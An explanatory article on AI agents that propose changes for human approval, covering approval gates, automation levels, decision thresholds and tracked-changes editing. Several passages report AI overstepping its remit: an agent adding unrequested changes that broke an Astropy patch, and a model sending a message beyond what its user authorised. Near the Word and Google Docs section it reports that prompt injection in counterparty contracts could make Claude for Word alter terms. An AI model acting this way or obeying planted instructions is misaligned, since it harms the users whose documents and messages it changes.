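# Agents that propose changes for approval: drafts, suggested edits, pull requests and plan modes

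## What does it mean for an agent to propose a change instead of making it?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a mailbox. Some agents make changes directly, for example by sending an email, overwriting a file or running a command. Others prepare a proposal, which is a change that takes effect only if a person accepts it. Most office workers have seen proposals as draft emails or documents with marked edits.

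Suppose an office manager has given an assistant of this kind access to her mailbox and her contracts folder. The assistant notices that the contract with a packaging supplier renews next Thursday on worse terms, with the price rising by 8% and the notice period going from thirty days to ninety. It can tell her this and do nothing more. It can write a reply declining the new terms and leave it in her drafts folder. It can mark up the renewal document, replacing "ninety" with "thirty". It can present a plan, such as collecting quotes from two other suppliers and cancelling if either is cheaper. Or it can send the cancellation itself.

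The draft, the markup and the plan are all proposals, because the assistant has prepared something that she can put into effect by approving it. The plan is a looser proposal, because the cancellation letter does not exist yet when she approves it, and she is agreeing to a description of the letter. The bare warning is not a proposal, because the assistant has prepared nothing for her to approve. The cancellation that has already gone out is not one either, because she has nothing left to decide.

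### The four parts

Every such design has four parts: the prepared change, a display of it, a decision, and a step that puts the change into effect. With the drafted reply, the change is the message, the display is the same message open on her screen, the decision is hers, and the last step is pressing Send. This is one of the simplest cases because the change and its display are nearly the same thing.

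With the marked-up contract, the change is a new version of the whole document, but she looks at a diff, a display of the exact lines or words that the change adds and removes. With the diff, she doesn't have to reread twenty pages to find one altered word. But the diff doesn't show a termination clause on page fourteen, because the assistant didn't change it, so she has to work out for herself how the altered word affects that clause.

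Programmers usually read diffs in a pull request, in which an author asks the owners of shared code to review a set of changes and pull them in. A reviewer reads the diff and approves it or objects. Merging, which puts the change into effect, is often a separate step, and sometimes a different person does it.

An approval gate is the point at which an agent's work stops until a person or an automated check lets it continue. Temporal, a company that makes software for running long-lived programs, documents a small working example. The agent has a language model analyse a request and propose an action. If the action counts as risky, the program pauses until an outside system delivers a person's decision, and it can wait for days without using any computing resources. The program executes the action if the person approves it, and cancels it if they reject it or the time limit expires. Other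 actions go ahead without anyone reviewing them, because whoever set the rule for what counts as risky already decided, in general, to allow them.

Cancelling a request when nobody answers within the time limit is the safe default for most actions, but the gate stops only the agent, and outside deadlines still pass. If the manager is on holiday and the request to send her cancellation letter expires, the contract renews on Thursday at the higher price.

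Outside programming, a gate can be a single line of text. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes how the to-do list service adds a confirmation step whenever a user's automation includes a bulk or irreversible change. The automation pauses and shows a short question, such as "Delete 12 completed tasks?", with the options Delete and Cancel. All four parts are present, but the display gives only the number of tasks, not their names.

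Many agent products require approval for single actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, call this runtime approval and found it in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined, including coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex.

### Questions, reports and undo buttons

Several other designs also involve the user and are easy to confuse with proposing.

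An agent asks a clarifying question to get information it lacks. For example, an assistant might ask, "Do you want to stay with this supplier if they drop the price increase?" The answer affects what the assistant prepares next but doesn't send anything to the supplier. A proposal can also be phrased as a question. If a cancellation letter is ready and answering yes to "Shall I cancel?" sends it, the question is a proposal, though it shows the user very little of what they would be approving.

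When an agent acts first and reports afterwards, a person can review the action only after it has taken effect. Sam B., in *Human intervention and review*, a help page for the automation product Magical, calls one version of this "supervised autonomy", in which the agent acts immediately and a human reviewer sees the logged decision within a set period. The page suggests this approach when catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough, and gives reordering stock as one example. Whether that would be fast enough for the cancellation letter depends on the supplier, who may have promised the production slot to another customer by the evening.

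An undo button also acts after a change has taken effect. It can restore things the software controls, such as a deleted file or the old wording of a paragraph, but it can't reverse what other people have read or done in the meantime. The "undo send" button in many mail programs works because the program waits some seconds before sending the message, so the user can cancel it before anyone receives it.

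That short delay is a veto window. It is the mechanism most similar to a proposal, but the change goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, whereas a proposed change needs approval first.

### Levels of automation

Engineers drew these distinctions long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their sensors and mechanical arms, introduced a ten-level scale that runs from human control to full computer autonomy. Most later authors use the wording of a 2000 revision. The table condenses that wording, as given in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), and adds the supplier contract.

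| Level | What the computer does | In the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The manager spots the renewal herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | It lists every option she has |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists two: renegotiate or cancel |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends cancelling |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if the human approves | The letter waits, and her yes sends it |
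| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | The letter goes at five o'clock unless she stops it |
| 7 | Executes, then always informs the human | It cancels and tells her |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | It cancels and tells her if she asks |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it decides to | It cancels and may mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | It cancels |

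Level 5 is proposing in its pure form. Level 4 comes close, and a draft that the assistant cannot send belongs there because the manager sends it herself. The scale also fits ordinary software. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to programs that help people explore data and found only five of the ten levels in use. One program proposes merging or splitting sets of documents and does so when the user clicks an accept button. Another has a module that recommends a single next step, as well as parts that work at other levels.

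Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the revision in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. To provide a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far, they divided the work into four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. This describes proposing agents much better than a single number does. The contract assistant finds the renewal date, works out the cost and chooses a response with hardly any help, so it is highly automated in the first three functions. It does nothing in the fourth until the manager approves.

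*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes the complaint further. On a scale with one dimension, every gain in automation reduces human control, and the paper argues for treating the two as separate quantities and designing for a lot of both. An agent that does all the preparation and leaves the decision to a person is an obvious attempt at that. The ten levels have another gap, at least for drafts and marked-up documents, because none of them includes the person changing the suggestion. The person can accept it, refuse it or fail to stop it, but people mostly fix part of a drafted letter and then send it.

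### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, adapted the idea to AI agents and named each level after what the user does. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. To show this, they run one request through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

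When the user is an *operator*, she does the planning and the agent helps on demand. It may suggest a search query or an action, but it does not act on a suggestion until she approves it. When she is a *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan, she edits the steps directly, and the two divide the work. When she is a *consultant*, the agent leads. She reviews the plan but cannot edit it, so she says what she wants changed and the agent produces a new one. An *approver* sees the plan only for information. The agent turns to her when it cannot continue alone because it has hit a failure, needs a password or needs her approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

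Agents propose changes at every level except the last, where the user is an observer. At the operator level, the agent's suggestions wait for the user's approval, and at the collaborator and consultant levels, the user reviews its plans. At the fourth level, the user is called an approver but, if anything, gets fewer proposals than a collaborator or consultant, because the agent no longer submits its plan for review.

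Feng and colleagues' example also shows how a proposal differs from a clarifying question. Before writing the final report, an agent whose user acts as a consultant may ask what she wants from it. An agent whose user acts as an approver has already decided on a casual document in bullet points and asks her to confirm.

They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends heavily on the tools an agent has. So a developer can limit the contract assistant to proposing in two ways. The developer can give it no tool for sending mail, so that it can only produce a draft, or give it the tool and require approval before each use. The second limit is only as reliable as the approval requirement.

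The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the scheme's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried the roles as answer options when piloting a survey of software developers, but replaced them with a plain five-point scale because participants found them difficult and slow to interpret. The labels also conflict with those in other schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists one in which the consultant is the AI.

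A level describes an agent's general habits, but an agent can have different habits for different kinds of change. The same assistant may file its own notes without asking but hold every outgoing letter until someone signs it, so whether it proposes has to be judged separately for each kind.

### What the design takes for granted

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many similar approval requests. A manager who has approved forty harmless supplier emails this week may spend the same half-second on the forty-first, even though it cancels a contract.

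Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can happen without repetition, since she may sign the first letter because it cites a clause number and she assumes the assistant looked the clause up.

A proposal therefore protects her only if two assumptions hold. The first is that what she sees matches what will happen if she approves. This can fail even if nobody lies. Wu and colleagues point out that a coding agent's actions along the way, such as running a command or reading a file, can have effects that never appear in the resulting code, so even a flawless diff won't show them.

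The second assumption is that someone examines what the agent displays. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user's simple approval to do so, and judge the risks to be similar. If the manager presses Send without reading the letter, the assistant has in effect cancelled the contract on its own, and the supplier receives a letter in her name.

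## When is a proposal better than acting or staying silent?

A proposal takes some of the manager's attention even if she turns it down. The assistant could avoid this by sending the cancellation letter itself or by doing nothing. Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out how software might choose among such options. "Mixed-initiative" means either the person or the software can take the next step.

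### LookOut

Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, used the example of LookOut, a program that ran alongside the Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

At a low probability, LookOut did nothing. In the middle range, it asked the user whether she wanted an appointment, and if she was too busy to answer, the question disappeared after a while. At a high probability, it opened her calendar and filled in an appointment from the message.

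The filled-in appointment was a proposal, because she still had to save it. But the reasoning applies equally to software that can complete the action on its own. A patent application that Horvitz filed in April 1999 lists "automatic action" and "suggested action with user approval" as separate options.

### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the manager wants to cancel the packaging contract. Horvitz scored outcomes between 0 and 1. The values in the table are made up, and instead measure each outcome's gain or loss compared with the assistant doing nothing, which scores 0.

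| Option | If she wants to cancel | If she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the letter | +10 | −40 | 50p − 40 |
| Propose the letter | +8 | −1 | 9p − 1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an assistant drafts a letter cancelling with a supplier instead of sending it, the user has to read the letter and press Send, so the draft is slightly less useful to her when she wants to cancel. When she doesn't, the draft takes a minute of her time, but she may lose the supplier if the assistant has already sent the letter.

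The last column weights each value by its probability. A proposal is worth 8p − (1 − p), or 9p − 1, which is above zero when p is more than 1/9. So proposing is better than silence once the assistant is about 11% sure. Sending the letter is worth 50p − 40, which is more than 9p − 1 when p is above 39/41, or about 95%. At 60%, for example, the proposal is worth 4.4 and sending the letter is worth −10.

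If the assistant could only send or stay silent, it would send above 80%. When it can also propose, it proposes instead of staying silent between 11% and 80%, and instead of sending between 80% and 95%.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation and the kind of change. Horvitz's examples include a user deep in other work, who is more disrupted by an unwanted interruption, and a user in a hurry, who loses more when the software fails to help. If the worst the assistant can do is file a note in the wrong folder, and the user can move it back in seconds, an unwanted action might count as a loss of 2 instead of 40. Acting is then better than proposing when the probability that she wants the change is above 33%, and asking her first is mostly a nuisance.

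All of this depends on a decent estimate of p. LookOut estimated p for one narrow question, using a thousand labelled examples. An assistant that manages a whole mailbox has to estimate p for every change it might make, usually without comparable training data.

### When she approves without reading

So far we have assumed that the manager catches every unwanted letter. Suppose instead that, with probability r, she approves an unwanted letter without reading it. The value of an unwanted proposal falls from −1 to −1 − 40r, because some of those letters reach the supplier. The expected value of proposing becomes 8p − (1 + 40r)(1 − p), and both thresholds shift.

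| Unwanted letters she approves unread (r) | Proposing beats silence above | Sending beats proposing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 95% |
| 10% | 38% | 95% |
| 25% | 58% | 94% |
| 50% | 72% | 90% |
| 77.5% | 80% | 80% |

Once r reaches 0.775, proposing is not the best option at any value of p. The assistant should send the letter if it is more than 80% sure and otherwise stay silent, as it would without an approval step.

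Careless approval narrows the range in which proposing is the best choice, mostly by raising the lower threshold. If she misses one unwanted letter in ten, the assistant needs to be 38% sure she wants a letter before proposing it. This weakens the case for speculative suggestions most, though they seemed the safest to make. Higher stakes raise the threshold further. If an unwanted cancellation cost 400 instead of 40, the threshold would be 84% at the same one-in-ten rate.

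The value of r also isn't fixed, because approval fatigue tends to raise it. The studies of permission prompts examine how often people approve without reading.

The table also assumes that she accepts every proposal she wants. In practice, she might miss one or put it off until the contract has renewed. If she accepts only half of the wanted letters, and the rest score −1, the same as unwanted ones, proposing is best only between 22% and 86%, even with perfect reading.

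Users may not accept a proposal they want if it comes at the wrong time. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a test in which a language model plays the user, an assistant may offer to schedule a meeting when the user has seen only the first few words of an email notification. The simulated user then often gathers more information instead of accepting. Horvitz had found something similar with real people. They wanted to spend more time on longer messages before accepting help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

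### Extra changes inside a requested task

An agent can also take initiative during an assigned task. Say a developer asks a coding agent to fix the date format on invoices, and the agent notices a clumsy tax calculation nearby and rewrites it.

If the agent puts the rewrite in the same diff as the date fix, she can't easily refuse it. She can reject the diff and lose the fix she asked for, send it back and wait for another version, or work out which lines belong to which change and separate them herself. If the agent offers the rewrite separately, she can say no and keep the date fix.

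This matters even if she reads every line. Suppose sending the diff back would do her 5 units of harm, and she expects the rewrite to do 3. She will approve the whole diff, although she would have declined the rewrite on its own. Including the rewrite in the diff has the same effect as a higher r, without any lapse in her attention.

An extra change that is approved along with the rest takes effect without a separate decision, so it should meet the standard for acting. With the values above, the agent should be more than 95% sure she wants the change before including it with the rest, but 11% is enough to offer it separately.

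Some additions are necessary parts of the requested change. If the agent renames a function, it has to update everything that calls the function, or the program breaks. A second diff also makes extra work for the reviewer, who has to open it and remember what the code does, so it would be silly to separate out a spelling fix on a line the agent was already changing.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case where unrequested changes did harm. The task was to add one option to the code that writes tables in a certain text format in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. An agent working alone made a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. In another set-up, a reviewer agent and a critic agent discussed the main agent's work. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main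 agent then removed an existing setting and added a new function, and the resulting 32-line change failed the tests. Anyone who wanted the requested option would have had to pick it out of a broken patch. This single case was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it can't show how common the problem is.

An assistant can also exceed its authorisation when it sends a message. In one scenario from *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user has authorised the assistant to send only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and the human judge accepted it. Another model's message added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and was judged excessive.

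### How people respond to suggestions they didn't request

The values in the tables are invented, but a few studies have recorded what people do when an assistant speaks up uninvited.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a proactive assistant to Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, and had 15 professional developers use it for five days on their own work. The assistant made 229 suggestions for improving code quality. Developers opened 52% of those that appeared just after a commit, when a programmer records a finished set of changes, and 46% of those that followed an unclear request to the AI. When the assistant offered more help after they had declined one of its edits, they opened only 31% of the suggestions and dismissed 62%. One participant said these felt "like advertisement".

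People may open a suggestion but still be reluctant to accept it. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. In earlier sessions with the prototype, developers preferred several small patches to one large edit, and one said accepting everything at once felt too risky.

Kuo and colleagues also timed how long developers took to accept or copy a suggestion. Developers averaged 45 seconds for volunteered suggestions and 101 seconds for requested ones, which Kuo and colleagues interpret as a gain in efficiency. I would hesitate to accept that interpretation if few users thought the suggestions reliable, because less checking would also shorten the time. Kuo and colleagues also point out that the volunteered suggestions were more often ready-made patches, which take less work to use.

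The harm from interruptions is clearer in a laboratory study, *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 programmers did three short tasks, each with a different version of an assistant. On a seven-point scale of disruption, participants rated the version that mostly waited for requests 1.6 and one that started conversations and edits by itself 4.6. They rated a version that also showed where the assistant was working 3.8. Participants engaged with 53% of the 398 uninvited interventions and didn't engage with 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, in which they turned to look, found nothing useful and dismissed or reversed the assistant's work. Average completion times didn't differ significantly between the versions. Because this assistant could change code directly, some of the annoyance came from actions rather than proposals.

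Outside programming, *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) followed 16 employees of a large software company for a week as they wrote essays, stories and work documents. An assistant made 1,100 suggestions, each of which first appeared as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Writers ignored 58% of the tags and opened the rest. They asked the assistant to write or revise text in 244 cases and kept the result in 206, or about 19% of all suggestions, though others may have given them ideas. Writers still rated the help 8.1 out of 10 on average, probably in part because they could ignore a tag by typing on.

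In ordinary chat, it is harder to tell whether a user has accepted a proposal. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 proposals a chatbot made about how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7% of them. In another 41%, they carried on with the proposed activity without agreeing to it, and in 24% they neither acknowledged the proposal nor built on it. Carrying on is reasonable evidence that a user consents to an essay outline, but poor evidence that they consent to a cancellation letter.

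### Do cheap proposals invite too many?

If the penalty for an unwanted proposal is only 1, an assistant can justify making many proposals. At the lower threshold of 1/9, eight out of nine are unwanted. A manager who gets ninety drafts to find the ten she needs will not feel well served, even though each draft breaks even in this calculation.

Before sending a draft, an assistant should consider what it has already sent the user that week. As drafts pile up, each further interruption becomes more of a burden, and the user reads less carefully. If the burden of an unwanted proposal rises from 1 to 4 and the user approves a quarter of the unwanted ones unread, the assistant should be 64% sure the next proposal is wanted before making it.

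One rule in Pu and colleagues' study made the assistant respond whenever a programmer finished a block of code, which happened 107 times. Many of the messages only acknowledged the code and asked whether the programmer needed more help, and participants ignored about half of them.

Pei and colleagues tested how well models judge such interventions on a larger scale. They gave ten models 400 constructed scenarios with emails, calendars and files, and had 20 people judge 8,000 responses. The judges rejected 45% of the responses, and 61% of those rejections involved help that came too early or went too far. But only 4% of responses were preparation, the category that includes drafts, while 69% gave a notice or reminder and 16% carried out an action.

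More proposals might have helped in some of these cases. For 75% of the actions that came at the right time but went too far, another model produced a milder alternative at the same point, either a notice or some preparation, that the judges accepted. But milder isn't always better, since about half of the well-timed reminders that judges rejected gave too little help.

Staying silent was also often the right choice. At 623 matched moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its share of accepted responses was 15 percentage points lower. It gained 6 points from useful interventions and lost 21 from moments when it should have stayed quiet. In a similar comparison of two Qwen models, the one that intervened more did better. So a general instruction to speak up less would help some agents and harm others. Because the study judged each moment separately, its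 figures leave out the burden of repeated interruptions.

An assistant can learn from its manager's refusals because it serves the same person it interrupts. This stops working when agents send proposals to strangers, as open-source maintainers have found with unsolicited pull requests. Whoever runs the agent decides how confident it must be before it sends a proposal, but someone else has to review it.

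## How do suggested edits work when an AI edits a document?

In suggestion mode, a document shows edits as marked insertions and deletions to accept or reject. When the contract assistant replaces "ninety" with "thirty" in the supplier's renewal document, the manager can see both words and choose between them. Microsoft Word calls this feature tracked changes, and lawyers and editors used it on each other's drafts long before language models existed.

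### What the file stores

In suggestion mode, an edit adds marks to the document and leaves the original text in place. In Google Docs, new text appears in a different colour and deleted text stays visible but crossed out, according to Google's help page. Word similarly puts an insertion at its place in the paragraph, between two tags that carry the editor's name and the date. Deleted words also stay in the file, between tags that label them as deleted.

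Accepting an insertion removes the tags and keeps the words, while rejecting it removes both. Deletions work the other way round. A reader who rejects everything therefore gets the original text back. Feishu's *Use suggestion mode in Docs* gives the same rule for another office suite.

Word records a replacement as two revisions, a deletion and an insertion. If an edit changes "ninety days" to "thirty days", a careless reader can accept the insertion, reject the deletion and end up with "ninetythirty days".

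### How a rewrite becomes a set of revisions

A language model normally returns plain text, which software has to turn into revisions. One way is to compare the old and new versions. The program looks for the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the old version into the new one, and marks them. This catches every change in the wording, including any the model didn't mention.

The other way is for the model to quote the text it wants to change and give a replacement. The program then finds the quoted text and proposes the swap. Unquoted text stays unchanged, but the quoted text may appear in more than one place. If "ninety days" appears in both the payment clause and the cancellation clause, the program may propose the change in the wrong one. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) compared edit formats on 97 documents, and this ambiguity caused all 11 failures of search-and-replace edits.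 The test used edits built from known correct answers, so the failures came from the format rather than a model's judgement. Edits that used line numbers avoided the problem but took more text to write.

An agent with access to files may use neither method. A Word document is a ZIP archive of XML files, and some agents in *WordInferBench* (2026) unpacked the archive, changed the XML and packed it up again. Even when the edit looked correct, Word could fail to open the resulting file or discard the changes without warning.

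### One clause, edited two ways

Suppose the packaging supplier's document contains this clause:

> The Supplier shall announce the new price 120 days before renewal. The price may rise by up to 8%. The Customer may cancel by giving ninety days notice before renewal.

The manager asks for better terms that the supplier might still agree to. The assistant returns this:

> The Supplier shall announce the new price 45 days before renewal. The price may rise by up to 5%. The Customer may cancel by giving thirty days' notice before renewal.

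The supplier gets more time to set its price. In return, the manager gets a lower limit on increases and a shorter notice period.

If the program marks this as a single replaced block, she sees the old clause crossed out and the new one beside it. She has to find the differences herself, and she can only accept or reject the whole block. If she thinks asking for 5% will annoy the supplier, she has to accept the block and then change the figure back by hand.

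The program could instead mark four small revisions: "120" becomes "45", "8%" becomes "5%", "ninety" becomes "thirty", and "days" gains an apostrophe. If each replacement counts as one revision, she can reject the 5% and keep the rest. But accepting or rejecting each revision separately makes 16 versions of the clause possible, and some are worse than both the original and the rewrite because the announcement date and the notice period depend on each other.

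| What she accepts | Price announced | Last day to cancel | Time to decide after hearing the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 120 days before renewal | 90 days before | 30 days |
| Both changes | 45 days before | 30 days before | 15 days |
| Only the shorter notice | 120 days before | 30 days before | 90 days |
| Only the later announcement | 45 days before | 90 days before | None |

In the last case, her deadline to cancel passes 45 days before she learns the price. Four of the 16 possible clauses have this fault, which the single block could not have produced. Word doesn't record that one tracked change depends on another, so it applies whichever ones she accepts.

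The assistant could reduce the risk by combining the two changes into one suggestion, or by adding a comment that they belong together. It could also revise the remaining edits after each of her decisions. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark for editing office files, proposes a similar test in which an agent removes one approved change, keeps another and recalculates whatever depended on them. It reports no results for the test.

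### InkSync

In *Beyond the Chat* (2023), Laban, Vig and colleagues presented an early research system for AI-suggested edits. They had surveyed 64 professionals about using chatbots to edit documents. Most said they worked parts of the chatbot's version into their own draft by hand, and 17% said they copied the whole new version.

The text editor InkSync used GPT-4 to produce "executable edits." Each edit contained the exact original text, its replacement, and a flag for whether the replacement added new information. InkSync compared the two strings word by word and showed the differences inside the document, where the author could accept or dismiss them. It discarded an edit if the quoted text wasn't in the document. If the text occurred more than once, it marked only the first occurrence unless the model's output specified all of them.

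Laban and colleagues instructed the model to prefer small edits to rewritten paragraphs. When two edits covered the same words, InkSync showed only the newer one. This prevents direct conflicts, but it wouldn't help with the supplier's clause, where the two dependent revisions are in different sentences.

In the first user study, 52 participants each edited three sales emails for a fictional travel agency, making them more professional and tailoring each to a customer and a destination. They had five minutes per email and each used three of six versions of the editor. People who copied suggestions from a chat window edited more slowly than people with no AI, and left about as many typos and informal phrases, roughly 13 per email. People with all of InkSync's editing tools left about 5. Most of that improvement probably came from the tools that automatically checked for typos and informal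 wording, because those tools alone reduced the number to 7. People who used chat with executable edits left 11.6, which wasn't significantly better than chat without them.

The emails also contained factual errors, such as a recommendation to visit a zoo that had closed in 2017. Laban and colleagues report that 28% of 200 edited documents contained minor factual errors and 12% contained major ones. It is unclear why the total is 200, since 52 people editing three emails each would produce only 156. Major errors appeared in 14.8% of the emails written with a conversational assistant and 6% of the others. Because they relied partly on automated checks, Laban and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound.

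### Warn, Verify and Audit

InkSync had three features for catching such errors. *Warn* put a notice on any edit that added new information. The idea was that a model may be unable to detect a false claim but can usually detect one that wasn't already in the draft. When the researchers labelled 200 edits by hand, they agreed with the model's flag 97.5% of the time. *Verify* gave the author ready-made search queries for checking the new information. *Audit* highlighted all the AI-written text in the finished document so that the author or someone else could check it later.

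To test these features, Laban and colleagues had 35 participants edit emails with an assistant designed to make subtle factual errors in about half of its suggestions. Participants kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate edits without the warnings and 43.5% with Warn and Verify. After a second check with Audit, they had prevented or detected 73%.

Time may explain part of this. Participants received about six suggested edits in a five-minute session and checked two on average. A check took 44 seconds on average, so checking all six would have taken about four and a half minutes.

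### Word and Google Docs

The AI company Anthropic released its Claude for Word add-in as a beta in April (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude for Word’ With Built-In AI Editing Tools*). Anthropic's documentation describes tracked changes as an optional mode that the user turns on. In that mode, Claude's edits appear in Word's review pane, where the user can accept or reject each one (Anthropic, *Use Claude for Word*).

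Suggested edits also appear to be optional in Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that users can turn on Track Changes from Copilot, which then marks edits word by word. Microsoft describes these changes as "visible by default", but this refers to how they are displayed and doesn't mean that Copilot always tracks its edits. One of Microsoft's example prompts begins by asking Copilot to turn tracking on.

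In Google Docs, several features of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, include a review step. For example, a user can ask Gemini to rewrite an introduction in response to a colleague's comment, and Google (2026) describes the result as suggested edits to review and approve. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini's suggested edits stay private until the user approves them. When a colleague suggests an edit, by contrast, the document's owner gets an email about it.

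But built-in review doesn't always let the user decide on each change separately. For Refine, a tool that rewrites selected text, Google's instructions list two choices, "Accept all" and "Reject all". If the manager used Refine on the supplier's clause, she would again have to accept or reject all the changes together.

A contract file from another company may also contain hidden instructions to the AI, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic's tests found that such instructions could in some cases make Claude for Word change contract terms or financial figures. Anthropic advises using the add-in only with trusted documents and lists files from a counterparty as a risk, but in the same documentation it promotes the add-in for reviewing a counterparty's changes. Tracked changes would show an altered payment term if the user had turned the mode on and read the revisions.

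### Do people judge each edit separately?

Small revisions let a reader decide on each change, but many readers accept them all. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with university students who had each written a short proposal for a data analysis. A model gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references.

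One group of students had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions separately, and 31% accepted them all. In another group, which could accept everything with a single choice, 32% did. The researchers treat the second figure as descriptive only, because a technical fault affected students who wanted to accept some of the suggestions. Still, having to make eight decisions instead of one seems to have made little difference to students who wanted to accept everything. In the first group, those who accepted all eight suggestions spent a median of 53 seconds on them, while the others spent about two minutes.

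A third group had to write a reason for every decision. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among students who decided one by one without giving reasons. They accepted sound suggestions about as often, at 86% compared with 81%. But writing reasons more than doubled the time they took, and many of the reasons were weak. One student justified accepting the made-up theory with "extra evidence always nice".

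The students approved descriptions of changes before the model rewrote their proposals. People reviewing tracked changes can see the exact new wording, which may help them notice problems. Participants in *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of an AI tool for long documents, found highlighted changes useful for comparing versions. But many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though the program asked them to confirm each change.

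Writers may also apply a low standard when they do read. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), some participants accepted AI text as long as it didn't contradict what they had planned to write. That test is reasonable for opinions in one's own essay, but it would easily miss a factual error such as a wrong delivery date.

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), which studied teams sharing a document, found that users accepted an AI's suggestions less often when it worked through the whole document by itself than when it replied to a user's comment. A user who had commented on a passage was already thinking about it, but an agent working by itself could leave many comments anywhere in the text. Users ignored some of these suggestions when they felt overwhelmed.

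### Errors in long documents

How much a careless reader misses depends on how many errors the model makes. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured these errors with the DELEGATE-52 benchmark, which covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting to music notation. They asked a model to make an edit and then the reverse edit. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merged the files in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference counted as damage.

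After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average across all 19 models was about 50%. Most of the damage came from occasional large failures rather than a steady build-up of small ones. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly altered it. Alterations are harder to notice, since a ledger with a wrong amount looks like a correct one.

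These results come from documents that nobody reviewed between edits, so they don't mean that a quarter of an edited contract will be wrong. After a single round trip, the three best models still scored between 94% and 97%. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) emphasizes that this was a controlled evaluation of how well models preserve information. Performance is improving quickly, from 14.7% after 20 edits for GPT 4o (November 2024) to 71.5% for GPT 5.4 (March 2026).

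Explicit edits should prevent some of this damage, because a model that changes only the lines it specifies can't corrupt the others. But when Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, the models' scores fell by an average of 6 percentage points. The models still rewrote whole files more often than they edited them with code, so this was a weak test of targeted editing.

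### Changes that are hard to see in the markup

If a program compares the document before and after each edit, every corrupted line will show up as a revision. Whether the reader notices it depends on how much else is marked. When an assistant corrects three spelling mistakes and also changes an amount, the amount is one of four revisions. When it reorganises the whole document, almost everything is marked. In DELEGATE-52, the researchers analysed one model's errors by task, and splitting, merging and sorting content into categories were among its hardest operations. So the edits most likely to introduce errors also produce the markup that is hardest to read.

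When an AI completely rewrites a paragraph, a word-by-word comparison may match only scattered words such as "the" and "of". The paragraph then appears as alternating fragments of old and new text, and the two versions are usually easier to read side by side.

Moved passages cause a similar problem. If the assistant moves the cancellation clause from page nine to page two, a simple comparison shows a deletion in one place and an insertion in the other. If the assistant also changes "ninety" to "nineteen", the comparison doesn't mark that word separately, because it treats the entire clause as new. The assistant could avoid this by suggesting the move first and then the wording change as a separate edit.

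A small revision can also be easy to see but hard to judge. In the supplier's clause, the added apostrophe and the new notice period look about equally important. Changing "may" to "shall" in "The price may rise" would replace only one word but make a possible increase certain. A reader clicking through forty comma corrections could easily accept that change with the rest.

An edit that looks like an improvement in style can add a new factual claim. Suppose the manager asks for a more professional tone in a complaint to the supplier, and the assistant changes "Your last delivery was late" to "Your recent deliveries have been late". The sentence is more formal, but it now means that more than one delivery was late. InkSync's Warn feature was designed for additions like this, but it relies on the model to flag its own edit. If the model classifies the edit as a change of tone, the manager gets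 no warning, and the supplier may ask her which other deliveries were late.

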